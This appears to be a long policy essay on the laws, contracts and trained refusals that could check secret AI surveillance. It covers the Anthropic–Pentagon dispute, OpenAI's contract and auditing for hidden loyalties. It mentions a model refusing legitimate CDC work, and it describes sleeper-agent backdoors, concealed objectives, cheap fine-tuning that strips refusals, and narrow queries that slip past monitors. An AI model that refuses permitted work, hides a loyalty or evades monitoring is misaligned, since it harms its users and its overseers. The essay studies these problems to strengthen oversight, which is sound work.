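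The board should have five members. In early 2025, President Trump removed two Democrats, and *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) says he did so without cause. The chair was already due to leave, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican. Without a quorum, the board can't open or close projects, though its staff can continue those it approved earlier, according to The Record. So the board couldn't now start investigating a secret AI system, even if someone told it about one.

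Its staff still publish reports. Williams has said that a policy the board adopted before losing its quorum allows this as long as one member remains. An April 2026 report largely praised Section 702, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes civil liberties groups' doubts about its findings. But PCLOB's *Events and Press* also includes a later report that found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity.

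Courts have not yet decided whether the board will recover. A district court ruled in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the president needed a good reason to remove the two members. The D.C. Circuit (2025), an appeals court, suspended that ruling two months later. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a panel of that court heard the members' arguments in November 2026. By then their case was harder to win, because the Supreme Court, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, had widened the president's power to dismiss officials (Scripps News, *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*).

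The district court's order mentions a rule that members may stay for at most a year after their terms end. Williams's term ended in January 2026, so she would have to leave in January 2027 unless the Senate confirms her again. If nobody replaces her, the board will have no members, and its staff will lose the policy that lets them publish.

### National-security exemptions in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive AI law in force, but Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the agency in case A is European and uses its model only for these purposes, the Act wouldn't apply. The exemption covers private contractors as well as public agencies, so the Act wouldn't apply just because a company trained the model.

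The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. An introductory passage of the Act explains that a system built for national security comes within scope if somebody also uses it for another purpose, such as ordinary policing. The agency in case A began with terrorism, but its results now lead to tax audits and refused permits. A lawyer could argue convincingly that the exemption no longer applies. The agency would presumably reply that it had only shared intelligence with the tax office, which made its own decision. Either way, the agency would be the first to judge whether it was exempt, and it would do so in secret.

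In 2024 the Council of Europe, a body of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires governments that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Under Article 3, they don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. The treaty says exempt activities should still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. People challenging a secret surveillance system would therefore mostly have to rely on older human rights law, which has no comparable blanket exemption.

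### Suing without proof

Anyone who wants to challenge secret surveillance in court must first have standing, the right to bring the case. In the United States, this requires an actual or imminent injury that a court can trace to the defendant.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners who were likely targets. They couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their calls, since the list of targets was secret. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four. It required an injury that was "certainly impending", and the majority considered this one too speculative because the government would have to target these particular foreigners, use Section 702 rather than some other power, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in intercepting their communications, and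 catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person, but the majority held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only fear.

The court also thought that somebody would eventually be able to sue, because prosecutors must notify a defendant if they use evidence from such surveillance. It later emerged that the Justice Department hadn't been giving that notice. After it changed its practice, some defendants were able to challenge the programme, including the one in the Brooklyn case. But the organiser in case A would get no notice, because parallel construction would make the evidence against him appear to come from a traffic stop.

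After Snowden made public the court order served on Verizon, the company's customers could show that the government had their records. An appeals court let them sue on that evidence, although their legal rights hadn't changed. Secret AI makes such evidence harder to get. Guariglia points out that government secrecy and companies' commercial secrecy together hide an AI system's training data and uses from plaintiffs and independent auditors. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

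Another decision would stop many people from suing even if they learned about the system. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages because the agency had sent their files to businesses. The other 6,332 had no standing for that claim because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's records. This reasoning is close to the view that surveillance doesn't harm people whom it leaves alone. By the same logic, someone whom the system in case A falsely labels a threat might be unable to sue until somebody acts on the label.

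The European Court of Human Rights starts from the opposite concern, that a government could escape review by keeping its surveillance secret. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it allowed five German lawyers to challenge a wiretapping law without showing that anyone had tapped their phones. The law's existence was enough because it affected everyone who used the post or telephones. The lawyers still lost, because the court found that Germany had adequate safeguards.

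In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights clarified when someone can challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that they were watched. The court first asks whether the law could affect the person, either as a member of a targeted group or as a user of a service that the government can monitor. It then asks whether the person has an effective remedy in their own country. They have to show that something about their situation puts them at risk of surveillance only if such a remedy exists. Zakharov, a publisher with an ordinary mobile phone subscription, won because Russia had given its security services direct access to phone networks, and people had no real way to complain unless they could already prove that someone had intercepted their calls.

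*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) is the closest of the three to case A because it concerned bulk interception. The court allowed the practice but required safeguards at every stage. It found that Britain had broken the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because ministers rather than an independent body approved the interception. The court divided the process into collecting messages, filtering them automatically, having analysts examine the selected ones, and keeping or using the results. It thought the intrusion on privacy grew at each step. The system in case A doesn't fit this sequence well because it both filters and examines the messages. A future applicant could therefore argue that the strictest safeguards should apply as soon as the model starts reading messages.

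European law is better for people who can't prove that anybody has watched them. But applicants usually challenge a published law or a programme that has already leaked. *Big Brother Watch* began in 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, and took nearly eight years. Somebody living under the agency in case A could challenge the published surveillance law, but not a system she had never heard of. Judges might ask what software the government uses, but the court has no inspectors to find the system.

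### What AI companies owe the public about in-house models

Most product laws apply once a company offers the product to somebody, so the definition of "deploy" matters for the company in case B. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts on AI. They thought a court could interpret "deploy" in most of these texts to cover more than public or commercial release, and a few definitions explicitly included internal use. They presented these as possible interpretations, not settled law. A company that wanted to keep a model secret would presumably rely on the narrower interpretation until someone challenged it.

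California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, removes some of this doubt. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but it also sets separate duties for models that a company uses internally. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are not public. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

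The company in case B would therefore have to consider its secret model in these assessments, and state officials might learn that it had a powerful system in-house. But they would learn only about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight.

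Surveillance isn't on that list. The executives who search customers' conversations for a troublesome regulator kill nobody, destroy no property, and supervise the model themselves. Even if they used its findings for blackmail, that would be extortion, but not a catastrophic risk under this law. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so the contractor in case A would have to assess the risk of its model escaping, but not the risk of the agency using it as intended.

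A secret project might also fall below the compute threshold. By the earlier estimate, a hundred-day training run on 10,000 H100 chips would reach only about a third of it. A project at a hidden site of that size could stay outside the law altogether if it trained a model from scratch with unusually efficient methods. Staying below the threshold would be harder if the project started from a large commercial model, because SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run as well as those used in any later changes.

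New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's approach and defines catastrophic risk similarly. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates a state office to supervise them. These rules would help officials find out sooner if a secret model did something dangerous by itself, but would do little about one that was obeying its owners. Illinois's SB 315 is a related state measure on frontier AI.

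The EU's AI Act defines danger more broadly. Its concept of systemic risk includes serious and widespread negative effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole, so mass surveillance by a powerful model could qualify. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

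Companies can show that they comply by following a July 2025 code of practice. The code requires them to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could cover the slanted answers that the company in case B might give to legislators. Surveillance isn't one of the four, but the code also tells companies to look for other systemic risks and mentions privacy as an example of where to look. A company that followed the code conscientiously would therefore have to consider surveillance, though one that didn't want to find a problem could easily conclude that there wasn't one.

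It is uncertain whether these duties apply to a model that nobody can buy. They cover models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and testing before that point. An introductory passage says the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The company in case B couldn't easily rely on this, because searching people's conversations affects their rights. The same passage says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties, but introductory passages only guide how judges read a law. If the company ran the model in the United States and never offered it to Europeans, the Commission might struggle to show that the Act applied at all.

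### Ordinary privacy law and case B

Older privacy laws may be a bigger problem for the company than the AI laws. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must have a lawful reason for using personal data and can't collect it for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Checking whether a customer might obstruct the company is plainly a different purpose from answering her question. The fine can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Customers can also demand a copy of the data the company holds about them. That would include a secret profile, so the company would have to reveal the profile or break the law again by leaving it out.

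California gives its residents similar rights, including access to what a company has inferred about them. The state's law covers employees, so it would protect the engineer in case B as well as the customers. The United States has no equivalent federal law, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about how it uses their data.

American surveillance law offers much less protection. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. The Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to break into stored messages, but exempts access that the service provider has authorised. The company may therefore be able to read conversations on its own servers without breaking that law, although an outsider who did the same could go to prison. But if the company broke into the engineer's personal phone, it would commit a crime under ordinary hacking law.

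Privacy regulators can inspect a company and demand documents, but they usually begin with a complaint, a breach or a press report. In case B, a customer has no reason to ask for her profile, and few people inside the company know that it exists.

### Which duties apply

None of the laws in the table requires a government or company to tell the public that it has a superhuman AI. The table shows what they do require as of December 2026.

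| Law or body | Agency in case A | Company in case B | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Warrant for most searches | Doesn't apply | Purchased data, and probably conclusions from records the agency already holds |
| FISA, including what remains of Section 702 | Court supervision of targets or procedures | Must hand over messages on demand | AI analysis that nobody logs as a query |
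| Executive Order 12333 | Internal rules | Doesn't apply | Any approval by a judge |
| US limits on audits, political records and covert action | Forbid several of its uses | Mostly don't apply | Uses that nobody can trace to the system |
| Reports to Congress | Required, but can be vague or limited to eight members | None | The public and most legislators |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism only, and no new projects | Doesn't apply | Leak hunts and ordinary politics |
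| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Little effect, since catastrophic risk leaves out surveillance | Must assess catastrophic risks from internal use | Surveillance, manipulation and blackmail below the casualty and damage thresholds |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Exempt if the use is exclusively for national security | Broad risk duties, but uncertain for a model that is never sold | Models that companies run outside Europe and don't offer there |
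| Council of Europe AI treaty | States may exempt national security | Depends on how each state applies it | Most of case A |
| European and Californian privacy law | Little or no effect on national security agencies | Forbids secret profiling of customers | Violations that no customer or regulator suspects |
| European Convention on Human Rights | People can sue without proof that anyone watched them | Applies only through the state's duty to protect people | Agencies outside Europe, and systems that no published law or leak points to |

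## Can contracts or the model's own refusals prevent it?

Contracts and trained refusals can restrain a government or company that depends on somebody else's model, but they do little against one that has the model's weights. A contract binds only the people who sign it, and the supplier often can't see whether its customer complies. Trained refusals stay with the model wherever it runs, but more training can remove them. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over both contracts and refusals.

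### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, began using special versions called Claude Gov in March 2025. The terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

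That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

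Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

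More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

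Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished it for exercising its First Amendment right to criticise official views on AI, and had given it no chance to respond first. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) quotes her view that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. Lin permanently blocked the designation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

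A month later, the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit, where two of three judges upheld the exclusion under the second statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The appeals court held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive.

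The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, though the decision doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as still open in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Congress might also intervene through a defence bill, mentioned in *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), that would forbid the government to designate an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

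### The government's case

Hegseth mainly argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, and in the Pentagon's view, Congress and the courts had already settled which uses were lawful.

The Pentagon also had practical objections, which Michael set out in a four-page memo on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" from a hostile company, with possible hidden biases or backdoors. Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He later said that its leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting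 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its own bans, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The government could also point to a case where a model's restrictions interfered with legitimate work. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a commander may not be able to wait for a fix during an operation.

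Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, thinks Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

Lin's ruling is a good answer to the fear of sabotage during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government had largely dropped its claim about backdoors by the time she ruled. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation in question. The ruling is less convincing about future models, because Anthropic decides what each new version will refuse. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon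 Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges relied on this point. They had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

### What the ban could enforce

The evidence that helped Anthropic in court also shows how little its surveillance ban could do. Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't stop anything.

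If the Pentagon had secretly used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. The company could then have sued or withheld its next model, but the copy the Pentagon already had would have kept working.

The ban still had an effect, because the Pentagon had to ask for its removal. That request started an argument that reached newspapers and two courts. But an agency willing to break the contract in secret wouldn't have needed to ask.

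### OpenAI's agreement and "applicable law"

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it prohibits mass domestic surveillance. After critics found the first published excerpts too weak, OpenAI added a sentence in early March that bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. Another sentence extends the ban to tracking people with personal data bought from companies.

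Most readers probably take "consistent with applicable laws" as a reminder that the law already forbids domestic surveillance. But a government lawyer could argue that the phrase limits the contract's ban to surveillance that is already illegal, which would leave agencies generally free to analyse records they lawfully hold. The law's meaning may also be secret, as it was when the FISA Court approved the bulk collection of phone records. On the lawyer's reading, a contract with this phrase would have allowed a model to analyse those records.

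Other words in the clause also limit its protection. An agency could say it didn't intentionally collect the American side of a foreign target's correspondence. "US persons" covers citizens and permanent residents, but generally not a foreign student or a tourist. The sentence about purchased data closes one of the largest gaps in existing law, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. Anthropic wanted a ban that covered even lawful surveillance, and the Pentagon refused.

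Barak, the OpenAI computer scientist, thinks critics have paid too much attention to the agreement's wording. He writes in Windows on Theory that the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds and its ability to monitor how the Pentagon uses the model. The agreement lets OpenAI run its own safety software and station its own engineers with the customer. For now, it excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and OpenAI's leaders have promised to announce any change. But Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information published.

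Barak argues that the safeguards don't need to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes many requests. Suppose the monitoring recognises only one surveillance request in 1,000. If an agency made one request about each of 330 million people, it would set off about 330,000 alerts. But if it made one request about each of 200 officials to find a reporter's source, it would have about an 82% chance of setting off none (0.999^200). Monitoring is therefore much better at catching mass surveillance than the narrow searches that a secret holder might value most. It works only if the alerts reach somebody outside the agency who is free to act on them.

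### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept published Pentagon contract documents it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause in which the Pentagon requested a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The clause was in P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

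OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause was in the final contract. OpenAI's spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released files was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

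OpenAI's own account supports the claim that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, though it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to supply one. The request doesn't show that anybody was planning surveillance. Soldiers ask about weapons and attacks as part of their job, and a model trained for the public may refuse to answer many of those questions. But training a model to comply with military requests in general may also weaken its refusals to spy on Americans, unless the developer trains and tests those refusals separately.

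### How developers train a model to refuse

A developer starts by writing down how it wants the model to behave. It then collects example requests with good answers, some of which decline, and adjusts the weights so that the model imitates them. Next, the model writes several answers to the same request, and people or another model judge which is better. A second network learns from these judgements to give each answer a score, r. In a common version of the method, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

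P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a refusal scores two points higher than a helpful answer, judges can be expected to prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the main model to write answers that score higher.

This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The model may refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another, and more training can make refusals less likely again. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents in total, removed many of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service and didn't have the weights. A company can screen what its customers do with such a service, but not what somebody does with a copy of the weights.

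In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution it publishes to guide Claude. The constitution flatly forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether others can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic's reasoning is close to Barak's argument about bureaucracies. It wants Claude to refuse, as human helpers might have, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

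The agency in case A and the company in case B would both do badly on these tests, mainly because they conceal so much. But Claude would have to know about the concealment to count it against them, and an operator who gives Claude one file at a time needn't reveal it. The constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

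OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 version lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never be used to facilitate. It also ranks instructions, so OpenAI's rules override those of a business using the model, which override a user's. This ranking gives a customer little room to order surveillance, but it can't restrain whoever writes the top-level rules.

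### An AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, instead propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, even when their users order them to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" because they would break the law for their employer whenever it seemed useful. They argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. They are especially concerned that governments could use AI agents to replace officials who might refuse an illegal order, and suggest that governments should be allowed to use only law-following agents.

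This proposal largely avoids Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives. Legislators write the laws and courts interpret them, so a model that refused only illegal orders would be enforcing their decisions rather than its maker's. The proposal would also help in case A, where a law-following agent should refuse to read domestic messages that the agency had intercepted illegally, or to pass on an official's request to audit a particular organiser.

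An agent that refuses to break the law would help less against surveillance that the law permits. It could lawfully rank protest groups for a private company, or combine many purchased phone locations for an agency that had found a legal justification. It would also need the relevant facts to recognise an illegal request, and an operator could hide them or supply a false legal memo. Even an honest operator might supply a mistaken one. If the National Security Agency had had such an agent in 2010, it could have shown the agent a real court order approving the phone records programme. The agent would probably have complied, as human officials did, although an appeals court later found the programme unlawful.

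### Whether suppliers should decide at all

Some people object to any refusal that goes beyond the law, because voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. A company that can veto surveillance could also veto a lawful operation that voters support, or trade its consent for a tax break. The executives in case B show why company leaders may be no more trustworthy than officials. A built-in refusal may be worse in this respect than a contract term, because officials can negotiate a contract but may learn what a model won't do only when it refuses.

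This argument is strongest for uses that the public and its representatives know about and have accepted. It is much weaker in case A, where most of the people who know about the system aren't elected officials. The public hasn't made a decision about the system, so a supplier that refused to help these people wouldn't be overruling one.

Lin and Thayer accept that a company may decline the government's business. They disagree about a supplier that sells its model but keeps some uses off limits. Such limits seem easier to defend if the supplier publishes them and tells the buyer what the model will refuse, because the government can then buy from another company. Anthropic stated its two bans openly. The Pentagon would have much better grounds for complaint if it bought a model with refusals it didn't know about.

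Because customers can go elsewhere, one company's refusal may prevent very little. The Pentagon lost access to Claude's next versions but had an agreement with OpenAI the same day. Refusals would prevent such work only if every supplier of a good enough model refused. Some employees at OpenAI and Google would like that, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they acted in a personal capacity and can't commit their employers.

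### The two safeguards in cases A and B

In case A, a contractor trained the model on government computers, and the agency has the weights. The contractor could have insisted on a ban on domestic surveillance, but it would have known no more about how the agency used the model than Anthropic knew about the Pentagon's use. The agency could also have found a less demanding contractor.

Refusals would cause the agency a little more trouble. It has already trained the model further on intercepted messages, so it could add examples that teach the model to comply. But somebody would have to write those examples, test the result and explain why the agency needed it. A few engineers would then learn what their leaders wanted the model to do, and one of them might object. This modest benefit shrinks as AI takes over the engineering.

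Both safeguards would work much better if the model ran on the supplier's own computers. The supplier would keep the weights, so the agency couldn't retrain the model without the supplier's help. The supplier could also monitor requests and cut off access. Monitoring is difficult for classified work, because an agency won't want a company's ordinary staff to read its prompts, but engineers with security clearances could do it, as OpenAI proposes.

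The company in case B signs no contract for its secret model. It presumably has a usage policy, but that policy applies to its customers, not its executives. The company also decides what its models refuse. If the standard version won't search customers' conversations for a regulator's weaknesses, the executives might ask the engineering team for a helpful-only version. Developers already make such versions for testing, so the request might not seem strange.

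### Secret loyalties and how to find them

A model with a secret loyalty, of the kind Forethought describes, could refuse almost everyone who asked for help spying on their opponents, pass every test of its refusals, and still help one chief executive do it. Michael's fear of hidden biases in a black box was a customer's version of the same worry. Lin found Claude no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, but that is only mildly reassuring, because hidden dispositions can be difficult to detect in any of them.

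Researchers study the problem by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and trying to find or remove it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made a model better at hiding it. A model that secretly serves one person might likewise behave well until it recognises that person.

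Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the aim, to investigate the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, as an ordinary customer could, and it failed. Four teams provide only weak evidence about how often audits succeed, but the difference in access plausibly explains the difference in results.

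AI can do some of this work, though not reliably yet. Anthropic's researchers reported in July 2025 that an AI investigator working alone solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Their AI investigators' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess.

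In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour, usually with modest effort, and knew there was something to find. Somebody with a superhuman AI might hide a loyalty far more thoroughly, and outside auditors would have only weaker tools to look for it. The auditors would also need the model's weights and preferably its training data. A regulator could demand these for the company's public model in case B, but wouldn't know to ask for the secret model's.

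## What disclosure and oversight could prevent it?

Disclosure and oversight could prevent much of what happens in cases A and B, provided the holder couldn't switch them off alone. Many proposals don't meet that condition. A chief executive can ignore a board he appoints, and an agency can leave its worst searches out of a log that only it keeps. A safeguard is much stronger if the holder can't get around it without help from someone outside the project, who may refuse or tell others.

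### The case for secrecy

The most obvious reason to keep an advanced AI secret is that news of it attracts thieves. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the firm Gladstone AI warns that American AI companies are poorly protected against Chinese spies.

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness also argues that, in a race, publishing AI methods could leave the leading developer less time for safety testing. A developer with a nine-month lead could spend six months on testing and still finish first. If publishing its methods cut that lead to three months, the same testing would leave it three months behind. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals.

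Anthropic made a similar argument in November 2026, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought the missing details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

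An intelligence agency can also argue that suspects will change their habits if they know what it can read. That is a good reason to hide suspects' names and the details of a technique, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules. Police still find phone taps useful even though the public knows they can tap phones with a warrant.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

In his essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo writes that he used to share Bostrom's worry and expected somebody careless or aggressive to win an open race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that a public report would mostly give the Chinese government information its spies already had. He suspects that project leaders and officials will exaggerate the downsides of disclosure.

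He also used to think the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted. In one example, the leaders of a project have made reckless decisions and fear they will end up on trial if they give up their power, so they ask their AI how to avoid it.

Kokotajlo came to think he had treated openness too simply. He now favours a compromise between publishing a model's weights and telling only a few dozen people that it exists. The public would know what the best systems can do and could criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the models, but terrorists wouldn't get the weights.

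McCandlish and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic withheld the details of how AI was speeding up its research, but let METR publish its estimate of how much. Rivals can still infer from the estimate that such a speed-up is possible, which may encourage them. The facts that matter most for privacy are even less useful to rivals. If a company publishes the purposes for which its staff may search customers' conversations, rivals learn nothing about how to train a model.

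Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing as fast as they can is easier to doubt than it was in 2025. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they did slow down, news of a breakthrough could restart the race. But each company would need a way to know that the others weren't still racing in secret, which would require disclosure.

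### Who needs to know what

Hardly anyone outside a project needs its weights, and different people need different facts to hold it to account.

| Audience | What the project could tell them | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | That the system exists, what it can do, the rules for using it, and how many people it singles out each year | Vote, protest and protect themselves |
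| Outside scientists | How the model behaves, through monitored access without the weights | Check the claims about its abilities and look for hidden loyalties |
| Cleared officials | Full test results, security arrangements and records of use | Check that the project's reports are true |
| Legislators | Its budget, data sources, purposes and mistakes | Change the law or cut the funding |
| Courts | The named targets and the evidence against each | Refuse or stop a particular search |

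The agency in case A could follow this table without alerting terrorists. The legislature's committee could not tell from the phrase "improved analytical tools" what the system can do or what the agency does with it. If members had heard that it ranks newspapers' likely sources, they would have known what to ask next.

Judges would need help to understand such a system. The FISA Court used to hear only from the government, but since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers who can argue the other side. It could also appoint experts who know how a model can be misused.

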